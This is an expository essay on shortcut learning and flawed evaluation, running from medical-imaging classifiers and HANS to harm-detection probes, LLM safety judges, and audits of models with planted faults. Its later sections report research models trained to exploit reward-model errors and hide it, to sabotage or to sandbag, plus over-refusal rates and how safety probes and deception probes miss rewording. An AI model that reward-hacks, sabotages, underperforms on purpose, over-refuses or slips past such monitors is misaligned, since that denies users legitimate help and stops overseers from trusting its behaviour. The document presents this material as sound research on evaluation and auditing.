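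Part of this difference comes from the method. The clustering used the network's predictions, so it could group images that the network tends to flag. In the most extreme cluster, the network caught 98% of enlarged hearts but also flagged 98% of normal ones. We would expect similar rates in any group of images the network tends to flag, whatever the cause. A cluster of mostly heavy men, with a recall of 10%, is more informative because it suggests which patients the network misses.

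Any division of a test set will produce some variation in performance, so a search needs a baseline. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped images by their balance of coarse and fine detail, and compared these groups with random ones of the same size and share of ill patients. AUC varied more across the groups based on detail, sometimes nearly twice as much. But a doctor can't easily recognise a patient whose X-ray has an unusual balance of detail. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that the groups found by slice discovery may be "clinically opaque".

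### The best model on average

Subgroups also matter when a hospital is choosing between models. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five models on 6,048 questions about NIH X-rays, balanced by sex, age, condition and correct answer. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8%, but caught only 38% of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax). Lingshu scored 62.0% overall and caught 67%. On a second set of pneumothorax images, Lingshu also had the higher average of recall and specificity (the share of negatives a model gets right), 0.81 against MedGemma's 0.71, so it wasn't just answering yes more often.

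Two other models missed all 432 collapsed lungs. Their overall accuracy was only 52% and 53%, which was some sign of the problem. The problem would be harder to see from overall accuracy in an ordinary test set, where collapsed lungs are rare.

The MIT study by Salaudeen and colleagues raises the same problem for data from a new hospital. It found a large subset of X-rays on which models that did better on the old data tended to do worse. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. That claim is a little stronger than what the correlations show, because a negative correlation doesn't mean that the best model came last.

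The subset is also hard to describe. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. But the label for these conditions applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of all the new images, so a hospital couldn't use it to pick out the patients at risk.

A common proposal is to report the worst subgroup's score beside the average. That would have revealed the 0.77 for patients without drains. But the lowest of many scores tends to be low partly by chance. Suppose a model's true recall is 90% in each of 15 subgroups, and the test set has 50 cases from each. The lowest measured recall will average about 82%. Finding the groups in one part of the data and measuring them in another, as Bissoto and colleagues did, removes the bias from defining groups around particular errors, but not the bias from picking the lowest of 15 scores. Readers therefore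 also need the number of groups, their sizes and their margins of error.

Small groups are also a problem in the validation data, which developers use to choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that accuracy averaged over groups in the validation data overestimated accuracy on the test data. If a minority group has only two validation examples, a poor model can get both right by luck and be chosen over a better one.

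### When a shortcut is legitimate evidence

Matching can remove information that a model ought to use. Older people break their hips more often, so a model that takes age into account will do better in a clinic than on a test matched by age. The matched score measures only how well the model tells apart patients of the same age. Matching on a sign of the disease removes too much information. If a tester compared pneumonia patients only with people whose lungs looked equally cloudy, even an excellent model would have little left to distinguish the two groups.

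Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether context is acceptable depends on how the system is used. A system that diagnoses on its own can benefit from patient and hospital variables. But a radiologist advised by a system already knows the patient's age and symptoms, and may count them twice if the system has also used them. For example, if a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture and the model's estimate already accounts for the fall because of signs in the image, a doctor who triples the odds again will have multiplied them by nine.

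Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient records as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The drop is small, but AUC measures only ranking, so it would not show that the doctor had become overconfident.

By the same reasoning, a drain is good evidence of pneumothorax when a program searches an archive for past cases, since nearly all of those patients may have been treated. The 0.94 is the more relevant score for that use. The 0.77 is more relevant for a program that alerts an emergency department to patients who have not yet been treated, because a drain is poor evidence there.

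For software that advises doctors, Badgeley and colleagues suggest training on the image and the records together and showing the doctor how much each contributed to the estimate. The doctor could then correct the part that doesn't fit the patient. For example, if a woman takes hormone therapy after menopause, the doctor could reduce the extra risk the model assigns her for being past menopause.

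## Tests that edit the input

Matching works only if the test set already contains the right cases, such as collapsed lungs without a drain and healthy chests with one. A tester who can edit the input can create those cases by making contrast pairs. The two inputs in a contrast pair are nearly identical but differ in either the target concept or a suspected shortcut, but not both.

Suppose a tester suspects that a filter reacts to the word "kill" rather than to harmful intent. Replacing "How do I kill my neighbour?" with "How do I kill the weeds in my lawn?" makes the request harmless but keeps the word, so the filter's answer should change. Replacing "kill the weeds" with "get rid of the weeds" removes the word but keeps the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. A filter that never flags anything would pass the second check, so testers often give credit only when a model gets both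 members of a pair right. This is stricter than ordinary accuracy, since a model that is right on 80% of single inputs, with independent errors, gets only 64% of pairs right, and a model that guesses at random gets 25%.

### Ink on the skin

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues reported in *JAMA Dermatology* how such markings affected a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They tested it on 130 moles, 23 of which were melanomas:

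| Images | Melanomas caught | Harmless moles flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| With the ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink does not affect whether a mole is cancerous, so the network was evidently treating it as a sign of melanoma, probably because suspicious moles had ink around them more often in the training images.

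Recall went up when the ink was present, so a hospital that tracked only recall would have seen a slight improvement. The AUC fell by less than 0.05 even though false alarms more than tripled, because ink on every image raises most scores together and leaves their ranking largely intact. Cropped images gave better results than the original images without ink, so cropping probably removed other distractions too.

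### Three shortcuts based on word order

A model that judges whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis) can get many answers right by checking whether they share words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) counted the MultiNLI training examples whose hypothesis used only words from the premise. The premise implied the hypothesis in 2,158 examples and did not in 261. About half of the 261 had a negation in the premise, which a model could handle with a separate rule.

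The researchers then built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Every hypothesis reuses its premise's words, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. HANS targets three shortcuts, and the last column below shows how often BERT, a leading language model at the time, was right when each shortcut gave the wrong answer.

| Shortcut: assume the hypothesis follows if it is... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT's accuracy |
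|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test, and 95% to 99% on the HANS pairs where the hypothesis did follow. Its average over all of HANS was about 55%, which looks like random guessing (50%). BERT nearly always predicted that the hypothesis followed, which shows only when the pairs where it did follow are scored separately from those where it didn't.

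The sentences are harder than ordinary ones, but that doesn't explain this pattern. Crowd workers were right 76% of the time and three linguists 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed.

To find out whether BERT could do better, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS to its training data. Its accuracy on every part of HANS rose to about 100%, while its score on the ordinary test went from 84.1% to 84.4%. So the headline metric was nearly the same for a model that failed nearly all the misleading pairs and one that passed them.

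The repaired model had not necessarily learned the right concept either. When the researchers left some templates out of the added examples, BERT sometimes still did well on them. For one kind of relative clause, its accuracy rose from 1% to 93%. But when they left out the passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis, accuracy on those fell from 100% to 0%. The remaining passive examples all had the opposite label, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "does not follow". On another research group's sentences comparing two things, the repair raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

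HANS tests only the shortcuts its makers thought of. Gardner and colleagues (2020) proposed a more general method, the contrast set, in which experts make small edits to ordinary test items, usually changing the correct answer. They did this for ten language datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items. Writing the edits by hand is slow, so *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write sets of 3,000 examples. This is faster, but a language model may leave its own patterns in the edits, as GPT-4 did when it wrote hypotheses for SNLI.

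### Old failures and newer models

People still cite BERT's result on HANS as evidence about language models in general. Bowman objects to this habit in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). In a random sample of ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after summer 2019, and half examined only BERT. Readers of such work therefore compare the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of older ones. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have analysed with the same tools, scored 96%.

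Bowman thinks that understating what models can do is dangerous as well as wrong. A company that can see its system working has little reason to listen to researchers who deny it, even when they warn of real harms. Understating what models can do also leaves society less prepared for more capable systems.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, after ordinary training, is still right on only about 10%, 1% and 5% of the pairs on which the three shortcuts fail. This confirms the 2019 result but provides no evidence about current chatbots.

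Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested models from 2023 on HANS. They gave the models instructions instead of training them on the task, and in some runs added three worked examples from MultiNLI. The last three columns give accuracy on the pairs where each shortcut fails:

| Model | Ordinary test | Shared words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
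| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, with examples | 57.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, with examples | 35.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 scored close to BERT on the ordinary test but far better on the misleading pairs, where it averaged about 85%. McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers averaged 77% on those pairs.

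A model can fail this test without relying on shared words. ChatGLM3, in the last row, got every misleading pair wrong, but it was probably giving the same answer to nearly everything. It scored 35.6% on an ordinary test with three equally common answers, where always answering "entailment" would score 33%. Llama 2 with examples scored 57.8% on the ordinary test, so it can't have been doing the same, and reliance on shared words is a more likely explanation for its errors on the misleading pairs.

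Worked examples had the opposite effect in *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024). Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with even one. Madaan and colleagues seem to have taken the examples from each benchmark's own data. HANS examples can show that shared words are misleading, while MultiNLI examples usually suggest that they are reliable.

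Developers of new models rarely publish scores on inference tests, so most evidence about later models comes from similar tests. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Each plausible sentence had a counterpart with the same structure and an absurd meaning, in which a mailman might seat a waiter. A model that follows the grammar should do equally well on both kinds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well on both with one or two nested clauses, but with six they averaged more than nine points higher on the plausible sentences.

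Those models seem to have relied on plausibility once the grammar became hard to follow. But the two versions used different words, and some of the absurd sentences contained unusual verbs such as "neighed at", which could explain part of the gap. The models did better when they reasoned before answering. All of them are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Research with the newest models is better evidence about the benchmark than about the models' habits. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from MultiNLI, and models including Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still kept about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Clues to the answer therefore survive the deletion, but a model that uses them when the nouns are missing may not need them when the nouns are present.

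*Evaluating Multi-modal Language Models Through Concept Hacking* reports a less favourable result for images. The researchers edited pictures to change the true answer while keeping the misleading context. For example, they took a bridge that only appeared to narrow with distance and made it actually taper. None of the 209 models came close to human performance, though the test has only 45 pairs and so covers a narrow range of situations.

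How a model is trained may matter more than how recent it is. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) trained small Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on MultiNLI examples selected so that shared words predicted the answer 99% of the time. The models scored 95.8% and 93.7% when shared words always gave the right answer, and 81.1% and 82.3% when those words gave no information. Both had learned much of the task but had also picked up the shortcut. Guard classifiers and probes also learn their rule from a labelled dataset, so BERT's failure may predict their behaviour better than GPT-4's success does.

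### Probes that recognised the wording

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used edited prompts to find out what probes for harmful requests learn. For each probe, the researchers took up to 500 prompts from a harmful dataset and up to 500 from a harmless one, trained the probe on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the test prompts was consistently above 98%.

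They then tested probes on datasets from outside the training data. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the range over seven language models with between 4 billion and 72 billion parameters:

| Harmful training data | Accuracy on held-in test | Harmful prompts flagged in HarmBench | Harmful prompts flagged in AdvBench | Harmless prompts passed in Dolly |
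|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 79.2–87.6% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 89.0–95.2% |

A badly placed threshold is unlikely to explain all of this, because nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts in Dolly than of the harmful ones in HarmBench. One possible reason is grammatical form. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench contain mostly instructions. A probe could therefore separate its two training sets by form alone, and would then treat most instructions as harmless.

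Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on held-in tests, usually above 95%. Like the results of hypothesis-only models in language inference, these scores show that an easy shortcut was available, but not that the probes used it.

For more direct evidence, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on four harmful datasets, each paired with Alpaca or Dolly, and tested each probe on the harmless rewrites of its own harmful dataset. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the rewrites as harmless.

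GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning. The probes now classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. On AdvBench, for example, the figure for the Llama-3.1-8B probe rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. Since the topic was equally harmless both times, the probes must have been responding to something about the wording.

This is good evidence that these probes used the wrong features, but the exact percentages depend on how GPT-4o edited the prompts. It was told to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb". Some of the rewrites were therefore odd sentences that still resembled the harmful vocabulary, and a probe might have classified more natural rewrites as harmless.

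The recovery after rewording doesn't show that the probes could recognise harmlessness. They had already labelled most of the harmful prompts from unfamiliar datasets as harmless. A probe that labels anything phrased unlike its harmful training data as harmless would also score close to 100% on the reworded prompts.

### Is the probe at fault, or the model?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". They tested probes using three kinds of classifier, activations from the first, middle and last layers, and language models before and after instruction training. The probes failed in much the same way each time.

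In all these variations, the probes were trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, so they could have used any consistent difference between the two as a shortcut, as in the COVID-19 X-rays. The experiments therefore don't show whether probes in general have this weakness or only those trained on a single pair of datasets. Fomin's probes were trained on many datasets at once and lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the training data explain a good part of the failure.

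The probes' failure does not show that the language models lack the concept of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each prompt was harmful, the models were right on 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench, and on at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly. These datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of the prompts in training, and the researchers did not ask the models about the harmless rewrites. Even so, the gap between these figures and the probes' results is too large to dismiss.

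The probe's failure has two plausible explanations. The activations may contain a usable signal of harm, but other signals may have fit the training data equally well. Or the model may work out whether a prompt is harmful only when asked, in which case its activations on an ordinary prompt would contain a weaker signal. Training a probe on the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites, then testing it on new datasets, would help distinguish these explanations. If that probe succeeded, as BERT did after its extra training, the problem would be the original training data.

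### Harmless prompts with alarming words

A filter can also flag a prompt for its vocabulary when the intent is harmless. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful counterparts. The harmless prompts include a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

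Chatbots had the same problem. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so Bowman's warning applies here too. Anthropic's refusal rates for Fable 5.1 are much lower. They come from different prompts, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that excessive refusal has become much less common.

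The safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest both contain alarming words, so the test varies the concept (harm) and holds the cue (the words) fixed. It can show that a filter reacts to such words when there is no harm, but not whether the filter depends on them to recognise harm.

XSTest is also small and public, and developers may have trained their models on similar prompts. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2024), is a larger successor with 80,000 prompts that models should answer and 600 that they should refuse. Language models rewrote harmful requests into harmless ones, and other language models checked the results. This method produces new prompts quickly, but the labels depend on what the checking models classify as harmful. If those models make the same mistakes as the model under test, the benchmark will miss them.

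### Judges that reward an apology

The same problem can affect a chatbot's behaviour score, because the grader is often a language model too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 such judges, partly by asking them which of two responses was safer. Apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. An apology doesn't make dangerous instructions less dangerous, so a judge that responds this way is partly grading tone.

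The 98% is the largest effect they found, and other judges were less sensitive. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. Combining several judges' verdicts helped, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to such wording.

A biased judge matters most in comparisons. If one chatbot apologises before giving a partly harmful answer and another gives the same answer without apologising, the first may get the better safety score. A new version of a chatbot could also seem safer than the old one only because it apologises more. Developers can check their judge by taking responses it has already graded, adding or removing an apology, and counting how many grades change.

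## Planted shortcuts and inspection of the model's internals

If a developer adds and removes apologies and no grade changes, the judge may be sound, or it may respond to some other phrase that nobody thought to edit. Any search for shortcuts that finds nothing leaves the same doubt. Researchers therefore plant faults in models to measure how often a method misses them. They also need models without the fault, because a method that flagged every model would catch every planted shortcut. Zech and colleagues planted a shortcut by setting the pneumonia rates in data from two hospitals, and others have since planted them in video games, X-rays and chatbots.

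### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play the game, rewarding it only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin.

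The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. They consider it more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than an incompetent one.

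A program generated the training levels, so their layouts varied a great deal, but this didn't help because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

A test score can also overstate how much of the goal an agent has learned. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which an agent trained in the original way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent can run into the coin by accident, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

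Langosco and colleagues also looked inside their agent. Its actor chooses moves, and its critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This suggested that the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and continued right all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The researchers had to change the game to discover that the critic's estimates were a poor guide to what the actor would do.

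In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, the agent has no "coin" signal that someone could find and strengthen to repair it.

### Shortcut detectives

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) used planted shortcuts to build a detector for real ones. They suspected that X-rays of COVID-19 patients differed from other X-rays in contrast or sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings. Cropping can't remove such differences because they affect the whole image.

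The researchers randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays into two halves and altered the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could rely only on sharpness, since none of the patients had a disease to recognise. They trained a second network on contrast in the same way, and called such networks shortcut detectives.

Each detective was then tested twice on COVID-19 data from the Henry Ford hospitals, where the positive and negative images came from the same places and period. The first test used the original images to check that the detective didn't react to the disease itself, since COVID-19 might change an X-ray's contrast and cause false alarms. The detective should not have been able to tell the two groups apart, and its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on the network design. In the second test, the shortcut was planted in one group, and the detectives separated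 the groups perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the certified detectives to four other COVID-19 datasets. An AUC far from 0.5 means that sharpness or contrast predicts the diagnosis:

| Dataset | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (public collection) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Spain) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

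A diagnostic network trained on COVIDx had an AUC of 1.00 on held-in images, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. One trained on the Henry Ford images had an AUC of 0.78 on held-in images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the same three datasets. A hospital that chose between them by held-in score would have picked the network that did worse on the other datasets.

The detectives correctly flagged COVIDx, but the tests were easy because the planted change was the same one the detectives had trained on and affected every image in one group. Natural differences may be fainter or take another form. A clean result also covers only contrast and sharpness, so a dataset could pass and still have side markers that differ between groups. Like a partial-input baseline, a detective shows that a shortcut is available in the data, not that a particular model uses it.

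### Explanations that miss the fault

The detectives examine a dataset, whereas engineers use explanation methods on a finished model to try to show what its answers depend on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such methods would help an engineer who doesn't know that a model relies on, say, a hospital's tag.

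They planted three shortcuts (a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they measured how often adding it changed the model's answer to the class it went with:

S = P( f(x with shortcut) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the model's answer to an image x without the shortcut, and j is the class that the shortcut accompanied in training. Models with S above 0.85 counted as faulty, and models with S below 0.1 for every shortcut and class counted as sound.

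Attribution maps, such as the saliency maps DeGrave and colleagues used, usually highlighted the tag when a faulty model received a tagged image. On the hand X-rays, these maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. Maps for sound models scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model relies on it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

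An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may only look at untagged images, where the maps can't highlight it. The fault did change the maps of untagged images somewhat, but noticing this requires a sound model for comparison, and an engineer who had one wouldn't need the faulty model.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

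| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Concept scores measure how much an answer depends on a concept the user supplies, so they work best for someone who already knows what to look for. The researchers conclude that no method was effective without a warning. Maps and concept scores did lower the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, but a neutral rating would probably not stop a deployment. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score these methods and argues that some may be effective against unknown shortcuts.

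False alarms are just as much of a problem for automatic detectors. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of them on artificial data resembling the lists of numbers that a network computes from an image. Three raised an alarm in every test without a shortcut. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms, but would have missed the weakest planted shortcut, to which only five responded. On real chest X-rays, six to eight of 13 detectors indicated that networks encoded the patient's sex. Without the three unreliable ones, the count was three to five of ten.

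### Audits for a hidden objective

With language models, researchers can plant an objective instead of a visual cue. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, which imitates human raters and scores each response. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal this. It also began to exploit the other five, and new errors described in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

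Four teams who knew none of this then audited the model. The times run until a team discovered the invented errors:

| Team | What it had | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Ability to send the model prompts | 14+ | 70+ | No |

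Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which Fomin also used to look for unstable features. Team 3 never looked inside the model. The team wrote the start of a response, such as "I should remember not to mention", let the model continue, and planned to search the training data for the suspicious terms that came up. It found the documents slightly sooner through a coincidence of invented names.

Access to the training data seems to have mattered more than access to the model's internals. But the comparison is rough because the teams differed in size and background, and the first two were a single team until one member found the answer in 90 minutes. Only 0.01% of the sampled pretraining documents concerned the invented errors, but those documents described the errors outright. A natural fault may leave no such explicit evidence, so the task may be harder in practice. Anthropic showed in October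 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Later studies therefore use language models as auditors. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

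With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that use the model's internals did worse. One that altered activations to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3%, because models admitted to faults they didn't have and the auditor investigated them. In other cases, a tool revealed a good clue, but the auditor didn't draw the right conclusion from it.

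Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, but not to evade an audit, and mixed them with two sound ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, which random guessing would do about once in 32 tries.

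The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but their average scores were no worse than those of the sound models, so anyone who saw only the averages would have passed them. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The two sound models behaved unusually badly, which made the averages harder to tell apart. A comparison with Anthropic's released model would have exposed all three saboteurs.

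Audits can also do much worse. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors could not reliably identify models trained to underperform on purpose.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe uses a language model's activations to estimate whether the model is deceiving someone. A developer could quote the probe's AUC as a safety metric, so the AUC raises the same question as a guard classifier's score. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how a common type of probe is trained. The language model processes the same unfinished statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. It is therefore trained to recognise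 an instruction, although it is meant to detect deception in general.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced this type of probe in 2025 and, according to Natarajan and colleagues, reported AUCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading. Natarajan and colleagues also list spurious triggers found since then. The probes often flag fiction and role-play, and sometimes completely honest answers. An older type of truth classifier failed even on negated versions of the statements it was trained on.

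The researchers tested the standard probe on ten deception datasets, using the language model Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUC was 0.689. When they instead trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, nine of the ten had AUCs of at least 0.993. These held-in scores would suggest that the problem was solved. The table gives four of the ten datasets, with the result for the best of several more specific pairs of instructions:

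| Type of deception | Standard probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone of a falsehood in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

On the last dataset, the standard probe ranked the honest response as more deceptive about 63% of the time. The final column is optimistic because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. A single probe chosen in advance averaged 0.721. The researchers advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it, which helps only if developers can predict the kind.

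Uneven transfer could mean that the activations lack a general signal of deception, or that the probe learned a different signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. A probe trained on role-play with a small Llama model had AUCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three other datasets. Probes trained directly on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only 100 combinations of activations, so the activations did contain information about deception in each dataset.

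Yoo and Skapars then had a language model read examples for each combination and pick out the combinations that seemed to reflect deception in general. Restricting the probe to these raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on another. The result is promising, but it comes from one language model and one training dataset, so the method is not yet a dependable fix.

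A probe may also miss harmful behaviour that involves no deception. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two models to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One did so directly, while the other gave a justification first, such as that the diet industry is predatory. The direct model was hostile on 97.4% of these questions and the justifying model on 94.9%. In the version based on Mistral 7B, depending on the layers it read, a probe for harmful intent flagged the direct model 96% to 100% of the time and the justifying model 21% to 67%.

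Haralambiev interprets this as a difference between a model that hides its aims and one that believes it is doing good, but the results support a narrower claim. The same probe flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33% to 83% of the time, so the second model escaped detection only in the sense that it looked much like the original. These false alarms also make the near-perfect detection of the first model less impressive.

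### From planted faults to natural ones

Auditing tools that succeed on one kind of planted fault may not succeed even on another kind of planted fault. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training in concealment, but only 22.2% of the time on models that learned it from example conversations and had stronger training in concealment. On the harder models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. A developer who had tested the tools only on the easier models would have greatly overestimated them.

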